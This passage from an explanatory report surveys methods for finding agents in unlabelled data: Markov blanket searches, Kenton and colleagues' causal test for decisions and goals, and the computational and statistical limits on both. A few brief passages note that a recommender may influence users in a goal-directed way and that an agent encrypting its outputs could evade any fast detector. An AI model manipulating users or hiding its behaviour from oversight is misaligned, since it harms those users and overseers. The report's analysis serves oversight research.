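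He gives no hit or false-alarm rates. His simulation was also designed to contain controllers, so it doesn't show how the program would treat a flame or a river.

Real data would bring further difficulties. The method needs the agent's internal variables. Nobody can record these for a human, although the developers of an AI system may have access to them. If the table omits something that affects several columns, the program may put the boundary in the wrong place. An agent may also change its behaviour during the recording, perhaps because it has learned something.

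A later paper, *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026), addresses part of the last problem. It describes a method that divides a recording into "regimes", stretches in which the variables affect each other differently, and uses Markov blankets to predict which regime each moment belongs to. The researchers tested it on artificial data and on real data from IT monitoring, but only with linear relations and two or three regimes. Moments close to a change of regime were hard to assign. The method doesn't look for agents, but a program that did could use it to avoid mixing an agent's old behaviour with its new behaviour.

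### Boundaries that move

A fixed set of columns can't represent every kind of agent. If a table records the colour of each square on a board, a creature crossing the board occupies different columns at different times. Partly for this reason, the thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* concludes that fixed sets of variables are too restrictive. It proposes looking for patterns spread over space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, if two squares are independent and each is black half the time, both will be black 25% of the time. If both are black 40% of the time instead, one being black makes the other more likely to be black. The thesis applies its definitions only to very simple systems of two variables.

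*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents a program that uses Markov blankets to find objects. It was published about nine months before Zarncke wrote, in December 2025, that he knew of no program that used blankets to find agents. The program works on systems with many small elements, such as particles, and labels each element as inside the object, on its boundary or in its environment. The labels can change over time, so an object can move or exchange matter with its surroundings.

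The program assumes that a few hidden numbers summarise what each of the three parts is doing. These numbers follow a simple pattern of influence:

- The next state of the environment depends on the environment and the boundary.
- The next state of the boundary depends on all three parts.
- The next state of the inside depends on the inside and the boundary.

The inside and the environment therefore never affect each other directly. Each element's measurements should reflect the summary of the part it is labelled as belonging to. An element labelled "environment" can't change directly to "inside" and must first become part of the boundary.

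The data contain neither the labels nor the summaries, so the program has to estimate both. It starts with a guess, then uses the current summaries to calculate how probable each label is for each element at each moment, and uses those probabilities to improve its estimates of the summaries. It also adjusts the rules by which the summaries and labels change, then repeats the cycle. Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times on each system, with 50 rounds of training per run, and kept the result with the best score, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity.

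| System | What it consists of | What the program labelled as an object |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | Five hanging balls that knock into each other | Usually whichever balls were swinging |
| Burning fuse | Temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 places | The flame |
| Lorenz attractor | One point that circles two centres in turn, switching unpredictably | The point, while it was near one of the centres |
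| Simulated cell | Particles that attract and repel each other | Five objects, including early and late forms of the membrane and nucleus |

Newton's cradle shows the advantage of movable labels. An older method with fixed labels always labelled the middle ball as the object, however the balls moved. Beck and Ramstead's program most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment. The boundary consisted of the balls that were colliding, so it was usually empty. In the second most common result, the object was a ball swinging on one side, the environment was a ball swinging on the other, and the boundary was the resting balls. Beck and Ramstead say these results match the two ways people usually see the toy.

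The flame is a good test because the material in it changes constantly. The program followed it along the fuse, and when one flame went out, the object disappeared too. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as labelling the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse.

None of the four systems contains an agent in the sense used here. The simulated cell looks the most alive, but its particles follow fixed rules of attraction and repulsion, and the experiment didn't test whether the cell adjusts to the effects of its actions. The program labels things by how they behave, so it gave the cell's membrane a new label when the membrane changed form. It always gave balls that swung together the same label, much as identical solar panels became one agent in Zarncke's simulation.

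The data were also easier to search than a shuffled table. For the fuse, for example, the program received the three measurements from each place as a group, so it didn't have to discover that they belonged together. For the cell, the researchers allowed it up to 11 objects. They acknowledge that the program divides systems sensibly but can't be relied on for prediction, because it treats every relation as linear and any departure from linearity as noise. This is a significant weakness if, as Dennett holds, prediction is what justifies calling something an agent.

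### Boundaries around things that are not agents

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to product design, identifies a cup's surface as its Markov blanket. It also points out that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. Yet some researchers have treated having a blanket as a mark of agency. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018), who say that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent.

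The idea comes from the free energy principle, a general theory of self-organising systems that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles, which gathered into a blob, and used a blanket to divide the blob into an inside and a surface. He first defined the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, then worked out their blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston didn't discover the division this way, because a different choice of inside would have given a different boundary. Friston also counted only the electrochemical forces between particles and didn't explain why he ignored the mechanical ones.

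A blanket can also include things that clearly lie outside the agent. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a doctor testing a patient's knee-jerk reflex. The leg moves when certain nerve cells in the spine fire, and either a tap from the doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can trigger them. If we take the brain's command as the inside, its blanket includes the spinal nerve cells, because the command affects them. By Pearl's definition it also includes the hammer, because the hammer affects the same cells. The patient's statistical boundary therefore includes the hammer, even though the hammer is not part of the patient. Taking the spinal cells as the inside doesn't help, because someone else could kick the leg, and that kick would then be part of the blanket.

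The blanket also depends on how much detail the model includes. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Adding these steps to the model changes the blanket, though the patient is the same. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish blankets as a modeller's tool, which they accept, from blankets as physical boundaries in the world, which they think require further philosophical assumptions. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the two lie on a continuum, which a sharp distinction obscures.

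Beck and Ramstead accept much of the objection. They call the definition of a blanket "too expansive to be of practical use", because every element has one at every moment. They therefore add a preference for simplicity, so that the program chooses the boundaries that give the most compact description of the whole system. They claim only that good labels help with prediction and data compression, not that the labels have any deeper significance. This is close to Dennett's view of real patterns. Their burning fuse is a fair answer to critics who had argued that flames and organisms can't have blankets because their material changes.

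Simplicity helps to choose between boundaries, but it doesn't separate agents from objects, since a flame or a cup can be part of a very compact description. It also doesn't determine which side of a boundary the agent is on. In the thermostat example, we could just as well call the room the inside. The heater would then be its sensor, the temperature reading would be its output, and the equation would still hold. Beck and Ramstead note this symmetry. In their fuse example, the summary of the environment tracked the flame's position better than the summary of the flame did.

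A blanket search therefore needs a second stage. Zarncke proposes examining the inside of each group for memory and goals, though his program doesn't do this yet. He counts an internal variable as memory if its past values help to predict the inside's next state, even when we know the present values of the other variables. The thermostat's setting qualifies, because at 20° the next setting depends on the previous one. But he warns that a variable can look like memory just because it changes slowly, so a brick's temperature might qualify too. He suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to identify goals.

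Another possible second stage is to measure how much control a system has. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use "empowerment", the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what it will observe afterwards. If four actions reliably lead to four different observations, empowerment is 2 bits, and if they all lead to the same observation, it is zero. Wilson and colleagues use it to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency in a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. But they built the agent themselves, so they already knew its boundary, its actions and its model of the maze.

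### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues test directly for agency as they define it, by checking whether a system changes how it chooses actions when the effects of those actions change. To turn this into an algorithm, they distinguish object variables, which describe what happens on a particular occasion, from mechanism variables, which describe the rules that produce it.

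In their example of the mouse on the ice, there are three of each:

| Object variable | Its mechanism |
|---|---|
| The direction in which the mouse heads | The mouse's rule for choosing a direction |
| The square where it ends up | How the ice affects its movement |
| Whether it gets the cheese | Where the cheese tends to be |

The difference between changing an object variable and changing a mechanism is clearest if the mouse plays the game many times. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square in a single round changes an object variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Making the ice more slippery in every round changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change and choose differently.

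The algorithm has three stages:

1. It looks for direct influences. To find out whether one variable affects another, the investigator holds all the rest fixed, changes the one and sees whether the other responds.
2. When one mechanism affects another, further experiments check whether the response is directed at an outcome, and whether that outcome matters for its own sake or only as a means to something else.
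3. It marks the decisions and the outcomes they are directed at, and assigns connected decisions and outcomes to the same agent.

In Kenton and colleagues' worked example, the original ice takes the mouse where it was heading 75% of the time, and heading right gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese. If the investigator alters the ice so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time, heading right succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. The investigator can then break one link at a time to see why the mouse adapts.

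| Experiment | Does the mouse change its rule? | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the ice | Yes | The rule depends on how movement works |
| Move the cheese | Yes | The rule depends on where the cheese is |
| Give out the cheese regardless of where the mouse is, then alter the ice | No | The mouse's position matters only as a means of getting cheese |
| Make the mouse's position independent of its direction, then move the cheese | No | The mouse responds to the cheese only when its choice can affect whether it gets it |

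The algorithm classifies the direction as a decision, the cheese as the goal and the mouse's position as neither. This is more than a blanket search provides, because it identifies the agent's choice and what the choice is for.

The algorithm can also find that a system contains no agent. Kenton and colleagues consider three variables in a chain, which we can picture as three dominoes. Once we know whether the middle domino fell, the first tells us nothing more about the last, so the middle domino is a Markov blanket. But changing the rule for how one domino responds doesn't change the rule for any other, so the algorithm correctly finds no decisions or goals.

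Mechanism variables can reveal goals that an ordinary diagram does not show. Some researchers had proposed a content recommender that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. They considered this safe because their diagram showed no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train such a model on past users' behaviour. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. When the model is trained this way, the system adapts to how its recommendations influence people, so it may be influencing them in a goal-directed way.

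### The assumptions behind the causal test

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm gives the right answer under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best action in every situation, including those the experiments create, and must not switch between equally good rules for no reason. The investigator must be able to replace the rule for any variable with any other rule, and the agent must be able to learn about the change. Under weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds the decisions, but it may also identify decisions where there are none.

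The proof also assumes that no two agents share a goal. Kenton and colleagues give an example that breaks this assumption, in which a human and a robot both try to satisfy the human's preferences. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Zarncke's program also merges agents, but it does so when they interact, even if they want opposite things.

The algorithm can also miss an agent. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, two agents each make a choice that affects the other's reward, but one can influence its own reward only through the other's behaviour, roughly like someone who gives presents in the hope of later favours. The algorithm treats that agent's choice as an ordinary event. An investigator would want to detect this kind of strategic behaviour in a powerful AI system.

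For unlabelled data, the biggest obstacle is that someone must choose the variables first. If the investigator leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will report the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. If the mouse's direction is missing, the algorithm will treat the resulting position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that the investigator knows how to measure and change, and making sure that no value of one variable logically rules out a value of another. Columns for "distance to the door in metres" and "distance to the door in feet" would break the last rule. An investigator can easily avoid such a pair only if the columns have headings.

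### Prodding a suspect

Zarncke compares the experiments that Kenton and colleagues require with the way people prod something to see whether it evades them. But a prod usually changes only what happens on one occasion. Blocking a beetle's escape route is closer to an informal version of the causal test, because it changes what the beetle's movements achieve.

People need far fewer experiments than the algorithm does, and they don't hold everything else fixed while they test the beetle. One or two well-chosen obstacles may be enough, because people already know where the beetle ends and what it is likely to avoid. The algorithm assumes less about goals but needs much more control over the situation.

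Investigators can't intervene in a recording, but it may contain useful changes that they didn't cause. If the floor in the mouse's world froze halfway through, the mouse's rule might soon change in a way that suited the ice. A method like the one in *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* might locate such a change of regime, and a second program could check whether any group of columns then adapted to it.

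This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because one cause can produce both changes. The frost might also jam a valve, and the valve's new behaviour would look like a response to the ice. Such a coincidence would be less likely if there were several different changes, each followed by a suitable adjustment, but a short recording may contain none.

### How far each method is from a shuffled table

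The methods fall short of the unlabelled case in different ways.

| Method | What someone has to supply | What it finds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarncke's program | Columns that include the agents' internal variables | Groups of columns with a boundary | It merges agents and doesn't test for agency |
| Beck and Ramstead's program | Matching measurements for each small element | Objects whose boundaries can move | It doesn't distinguish agents from objects |
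| Kenton and colleagues' algorithm | Chosen variables and the ability to change their mechanisms | Decisions and goals | It can't form the variables or work from a recording alone |
| Wilson and colleagues' measure | A complete model of the agent | A degree of agency | It doesn't look for the agent |

Gunnar Zarncke's program comes closest to the task in the input it accepts, since it needs no column headings and no grouping of the columns. Its output is much further from what is needed, because even a correct boundary might belong to an object that isn't an agent, such as a cup. The Foresight Institute entry for his 2026 project still describes the method as something to develop. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm produces a result close to what Zarncke wants, but it starts after somebody has done the hardest part of his task.

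A blanket search could find candidate groups of columns, and causal experiments could then check whether each group adapts when the effects of its actions change. The experiments would rule out cups and flames. If the investigator tested the parts of each group as well as the whole, the experiments could also separate a wolf from a sheep that the search had merged, since the two animals pursue different goals.

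This would work best on systems the investigator can rerun, such as many simulations and some AI systems. The investigator can fix column 17 at a constant value without knowing what the column means. Changing a mechanism is harder, because the investigator has to find the code that links the columns and give any agent time to learn about the change. Even so, a rerunnable unlabelled simulation is a more promising place to start than an unlabelled recording, and it is closer to the conditions in which people succeed at identifying agents.

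## The computing time and data that agent discovery needs

Zarncke cited the human ability to identify agents in reply to the worry that finding agents in unlabelled data might be computationally infeasible. That worry covers several problems. There may be too many possible groupings of columns to check, or too few rows of data to check them with. Some questions may also be impossible to answer from the data, however fast the computer is.

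### Too many groupings

If every column belongs to exactly one group, there are 15 ways to group four columns. To count the groupings of n + 1 columns, suppose that k of the first n columns are not in the last column's group. We can choose those k columns in C(n, k) ways and then group them in B(k) ways, so the total is

B(n + 1) = C(n, 0) × B(0) + C(n, 1) × B(1) + … + C(n, n) × B(n),

where B(0) = 1. For four columns this gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 15. A program could instead look for one agent at a time and decide whether each column is sensory, active, internal or external, which allows 4^n answers.

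| Columns | Ways to group them | Ways to give each one of four roles | Time to check every grouping at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115,975 | about 1 million | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 20 | about 5 × 10^13 | about 10^12 | 14 hours |
| 30 | about 8 × 10^23 | about 10^18 | 27 million years |

A problem with many candidate solutions can still be easy if there is a quick way to rule most of them out. Twenty names can be ordered in about 2 × 10^18 ways, but a person can alphabetise them in a few minutes because each comparison rules out many orders at once. The difficulty of agent discovery depends on whether it has a similar shortcut.

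Zarncke's program uses clustering as its shortcut, repeatedly merging the two most similar clusters. With 400 columns there are 79,800 pairs of columns to compare and at most 799 different clusters to test, which is easy for a computer. But this method is greedy, meaning that it makes the merge that looks best at each step and never undoes it. Suppose that a table records the positions of a wolf and a sheep and one memory variable for each animal. If the two positions share more information with each other than with the memories, the program merges the positions first. It then never tests the correct grouping, which puts each position with its own animal's memory, however many clusters it produces.

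Zarncke describes his algorithm as combinatorial in the number of variables, though the clustering step doesn't grow that fast. Assigning roles to the columns could, because there are 177,147 ways to divide eleven columns into sensory, active and internal ones, but a program can avoid this by classifying each column separately. The boundary test is harder to speed up because it depends on the present values of every column in the cluster, and the number of combinations of those values grows exponentially with the number of columns.

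### Too few rows

To test a boundary, the program has to estimate what happens next in each situation the cluster can be in. Each extra column with two possible values doubles the number of situations. A creature that occupies eleven such columns has 2,048 situations, and one that occupies twenty has about a million. If the program needed 100 rows for each of the million, a simulation recording one row per second would have to run for more than three years. The number of situations may be smaller in practice because many combinations may never occur, but most real measurements have more than two values, which increases it.

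A recording that is too short also produces leaks that aren't there. Suppose that a program measures the information shared by two binary variables, given k others, simply by counting how often each combination occurs. If the true leak is zero and all situations are equally common, the program will on average report a leak of roughly

2^k / (2N ln 2) bits,

where N is the number of rows. With ten other variables and 10,000 rows, this is about 0.07 bits. A program that accepts leaks of up to 0.01 bits would therefore reject a perfect boundary. It would then try larger clusters, which need even more data, and might end up merging everything into one agent. Reducing the false leak to 0.01 bits would take about 74,000 rows with ten other variables and 76 million with twenty. A better program could estimate the false leak and subtract it, but it would still have to distinguish a small real leak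 from random variation.

*Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) presents a more efficient test, the first for which the number of samples needed grows more slowly than the number of situations, and proves that no test can do much better in several important cases. The number of samples still grows as a power of the number of situations, and therefore exponentially with the number of columns. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (2025) proves lower limits on the data needed to test the quantity that Zarncke's program uses to measure leaks. Such results usually assume independent samples, but successive rows of a recording tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 rows usually contain less information than 10,000 independent samples.

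### A limit on tests with continuous measurements

Counting situations fails for a continuous quantity such as temperature, because the same exact value almost never occurs twice. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that a test for dependence between two variables, given a continuous third variable, can't be useful if it must limit false alarms in every case. If its false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every continuous distribution without such dependence, it will detect real dependence at most 5% of the time too. This holds for any sample size, even if all the measurements lie within a known range.

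*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two quantities that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a third quantity plus some random noise. In the example, the two have a correlation of about 0.89. Someone who knew to check that digit would find that the third quantity explains the whole correlation, but anyone else would conclude that the first two are directly related. For any real dependence, there is a hidden explanation of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from it.

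Allowing a small leak, as Zarncke does, doesn't avoid the problem, because the apparent leak in this example is large. Rounding readings to the limited number of digits a computer stores doesn't help much either, since almost every combination of readings will still occur just once.

The theorem doesn't apply if the conditioning variable has only a few values, because the program can then test the two variables separately at each value. Shah and Peters also note that a valid and useful test exists if we already know how one of the two variables depends on the conditioning variable. Otherwise we have to make an assumption, such as that small changes in temperature have small effects.

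With such an assumption, a program can use Shah and Peters's test. The test predicts each of the two variables from the third, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions tend to rise and fall together. It is reliable if the predictions improve quickly enough as data accumulate, with the product of their mean squared errors shrinking faster than 1/N. But it averages over all situations, so it can miss a leak that pushes the two errors in the same direction by day and in opposite directions by night.

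He and colleagues doubt that anything like a hidden thirtieth digit causes the failures analysts commonly see. They traced many of the false alarms in a more flexible kind of test to ordinary prediction errors. They also found that adjusting the test to detect more kinds of dependence tended to cause more false alarms.

These results rule out a boundary test that makes no assumptions, but they don't rule out one that works in the real world. The human visual system presumably relies on similar assumptions about smoothness. Zarncke wants to avoid assuming in advance which things are agents, and a program can do that while still assuming that temperature has gradual effects.

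### Missing causes and changing agents

More rows don't help if the table omits an important variable. Suppose two thermostats in separate houses are unconnected, but each turns its heater on for 80% of cold days and 20% of mild ones. Half the days are cold, at random, and nobody records the weather. Both heaters will be on for 34% of days, compared with 25% if they were independent. They share about 0.10 bits of information, ten times the 0.01-bit limit, so the program may treat the two thermostats as parts of one agent. A longer recording would only strengthen the apparent evidence for this mistake. Adding a column for the weather would reduce the apparent leak to zero, but the program can't do this without weather records.

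A change in the agent can have the opposite effect and hide a real connection. If an animal moves towards light in the first half of a recording and away from it in the second, its movement may have no overall correlation with light. The program might then conclude that the animal's eyes aren't connected to the rest of it. Splitting the recording at the right moment solves this, but leaves half as many rows for estimating each rule.

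The boundary test needs long recordings, but an agent by definition adjusts to the effects of its actions, and a longer recording gives it more time to change. Rerunning a simulation many times from the same starting point would help, because each run can be short.

### Factors that the data cannot identify

Even unlimited data can be consistent with more than one set of agents. Each pixel in a video, for example, may depend on several underlying factors, and a program has to work out those factors before it can group them into agents. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that working out the factors is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

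Suppose two factors, x and y, are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are then also independent and follow that same curve. No program can determine from the resulting data alone whether x and y or the two mixtures are the real factors. The theorem extends this to other continuous distributions of independent factors, and there are infinitely many such mixtures.

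Locatello and colleagues also found in experiments that existing methods produced factors with the statistical properties they were designed to have, but without labels there seemed to be no way to identify the models that had separated the factors well. Muppidi's network similarly needed labels or human inspection to determine which slots contained agents.

The theorem treats the data as an unordered collection, whereas the rows of Zarncke's table are ordered in time. Suppose x changes slowly and y takes a new random value in every row. Each mixture then helps predict the other's next value, but x and y don't help predict each other. A program that assumes separate things don't predict each other can therefore identify x and y as the real factors. If both factors change in exactly the same way over time, the ambiguity remains.

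The theorem also matters less if each column already measures a single thing, because the program then only has to group the columns, not unmix them. The theorem matters more for agents that move across columns, such as a creature crossing a board whose squares are recorded separately.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Observers face another ambiguity when they infer goals, because different explanations can predict the same behaviour. If a dot moves straight to a balloon, it may want to reach the balloon and be good at planning. It could also want to avoid the balloon and be as bad at planning as possible, or it could have no goals and follow a rule that produces these moves.

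Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), show that this problem is general if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent plans. For any behaviour and any goal, some way of planning would lead from that goal to that behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the strange explanations are about as simple as any. Turning a perfect planner into a perfectly bad one, for example, takes little more than a minus sign. They also argue that the true explanation of a person's behaviour, which has to include the person's biases, is probably more complicated than these.

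Simplicity works well in physics, even though we can also divide a record of falling stones into laws and starting conditions in countless ways. One could therefore object that this argument would wrongly rule out relying on simplicity there too. But a physicist mainly needs the right predictions, and it matters less which of two equivalent descriptions produces them. Someone who wants to know what an AI system is trying to do needs to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

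A better response is to assume that agents are at least somewhat competent. Baker and colleagues built this assumption into their inverse planning program, and people seem to make a similar one. It rules out the perfectly bad planner, but an observer who assumes too much competence will conclude that an agent wanted the results of its mistakes.

The result is less of a problem for detecting an agent than for identifying its goal. A good planner that wants the balloon and a perfectly bad one that wants to avoid it are both agents. If the dot still reaches the balloon after an experimenter moves the balloon, a rule that produces this behaviour without including a goal becomes longer and less plausible.

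### NP-hard problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares a method that takes n² steps with one that takes 2^n, both running at 100,000 steps per second.

| Size of the input (n) | n² steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
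| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 130,312 days |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10^17 years |

A faster computer would hardly change this, because doubling its speed lets the slower method handle an input only one unit larger.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as giant sudoku puzzles. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. To show that a problem is NP-hard, researchers find a quick way to rewrite any case of a known NP-hard problem as a case of the new one.

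One way to look for agents would be to draw a diagram of which variables directly influence which others, then look for boundaries in it. A Bayesian network is such a diagram, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) proves that finding the simplest network that fits a distribution exactly is NP-hard. The proof converts a problem already known to be hard into the problem of finding this network. We can picture the known problem as deciding whether every loop in a map of one-way streets can be broken by closing at most k streets.

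Chickering and colleagues' result holds even if the algorithm is given the exact distribution and can instantly and correctly test whether two variables are independent given some others. So neither more data nor a better independence test would remove this obstacle. The result also holds when at most three arrows may point to each variable.

However, their proof depends on hidden variables that affect the recorded ones. If a network of the recorded variables captures all their dependences and independences, and the algorithm is given a limit on how many arrows point to each variable, the number of independence tests needed grows polynomially with the number of variables. A fast method also exists for some cases with hidden variables, if the algorithm is given an order of the variables that fits the best network. Chickering and colleagues think these conditions will seldom hold in practice.

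A recording may come closer to meeting these conditions than most data, because causes come before effects. If the rows are close enough together in time that nothing influences anything else within a single row, the order of the rows gives an order for the variables. Knowing that order would not solve the problem of how much data each test needs. Finding the simplest network may also be harder than finding agents, since a program could find one creature's boundary without working out how the rest of the world is connected.

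### When goal inference is tractable

*How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) shows that the inverse planning programs Baker and colleagues tested in mazes are tractable. But these programs assume that an agent pursues only one goal at a time, or one main goal with a series of intermediate ones. In Blokpoel's example of two simultaneous goals, a mother watches her son choose a chocolate bar over a sour apple and infers that he is hungry and also wants something sweet.

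If the son may or may not have each of ten possible wishes, there are 1,024 combinations, and with thirty wishes there are about a billion. Blokpoel proves that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard in general. In the proof, each observed action is a clue that at least one of three statements about the agent's goals is true. Finding a set of goals that satisfies every clue is a standard NP-hard problem.

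Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, studied which restrictions make the problem tractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise the results:

| What is limited | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of actions observed, options for each action, number of simultaneous goals | No |
| Number of actions observed, options for each action, possible values of each goal | No |
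| Number of simultaneous goals, possible values of each goal | Yes |
| Uncertainty about the most probable combination of goals, possible values of each goal | Yes |

A goal might be "what the son wants to eat", and its possible values would be the different foods. Three goals with four possible values each give 64 combinations, however many actions the observer sees, but with 1,000 possible values each they give a billion. Every known tractable case requires each goal to have few possible values.

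It is less clear why human goals should meet this requirement. Zeppi and Blokpoel examine the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's "mindshaping" hypothesis, which holds that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and therefore easier to understand. They find that mindshaping could explain why people pursue few goals at once or behave unambiguously, but that no known cultural process limits the number of possible values for each goal. Even if Zawidzki is right, his explanation wouldn't apply to agents that have never been part of human culture.

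Observers might instead consider only a few likely goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) tests this idea with a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. The study's model generates words that fit the blocks stacked so far, then rejects those that would make the person's actions irrational. It was about as accurate as a program that evaluated hundreds of possible words, but needed far less computation. It also matched people's guesses better, including the mistakes they made when the first few letters were misleading.

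Some problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Blokpoel points out that finding even an approximately most probable explanation in a Bayesian network is intractable in general. A shortcut works only if the situation has some structure it can use, such as the fact that only a few English words begin with a given set of letters.

People often infer goals within seconds. If no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, people must be solving a restricted or approximate version of the task rather than the general version exactly. Their success is therefore evidence about Zarncke's data only if those data have the same helpful structure, as premise 4 requires.

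But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out a useful detector. Programs routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems in scheduling and chip design because those instances have structure that the programs can use. These proofs also don't show that grouping columns into agents is itself NP-hard.

### Learning the algorithm from examples

A fast detector could exist but be very hard to find. An engineer might train a program on examples of human judgements instead of repeating evolution's long search. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that learning human-like behaviour from data in this way is intractable.

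The theorem concerns a learner that receives examples of situations and human responses to them. The learner has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that responds suitably to new situations slightly more often than random choice would. For example, if 5 out of 100 possible responses are suitable, the program only has to succeed slightly more than 5% of the time. The margin over random choice may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly.

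Van Rooij and colleagues base their proof on a problem already known to be intractable. The task is to decide which of two cases holds for a set of data: either some short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. An efficient learner that found a program slightly better than chance whenever one existed would solve this problem efficiently, so Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learner exists.

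In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the data in the proof need not resemble human behaviour. The proof requires the learner to succeed on any data that a computer can generate efficiently, so it shows only that some data are hard to learn from, which researchers already knew.

Guerzhoy adds that the same argument would also rule out learning to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to do long ago. It would even imply that no program could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, and a learning method suited to that structure may succeed where a method for arbitrary data would fail.

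According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only data that a computer can generate efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this rules out too little. It still allows responses produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. Limited working memory weakens the objection that people can carry out any algorithm, including one that scrambles its input. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps could become part of the training data and make learning easier.

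Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and colleagues would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour to show that learning from it is intractable, and that they don't have one. His objection seems right, though he acknowledges that he hasn't proved that such learning is tractable.

Even a corrected theorem might not apply to a specialised program. It would concern human behaviour as a whole, and a hard problem can have easy parts, such as classifying the six intentions in Berretty and colleagues' recordings. Engineers can also write some of the rules themselves instead of having the program learn everything. The theorem would be a problem for such a program mainly if premise 3 were false, because learning to detect agents would then require learning most other human knowledge.

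Hash functions and encryption limit what any fast detector can find. If an agent encrypted its outputs with a sound method and a secret key, a fast program given only those outputs couldn't distinguish them from noise. A table that included the key and the agent's other internal variables would contain enough information to reveal the pattern, but the program would still have to discover how to combine them.
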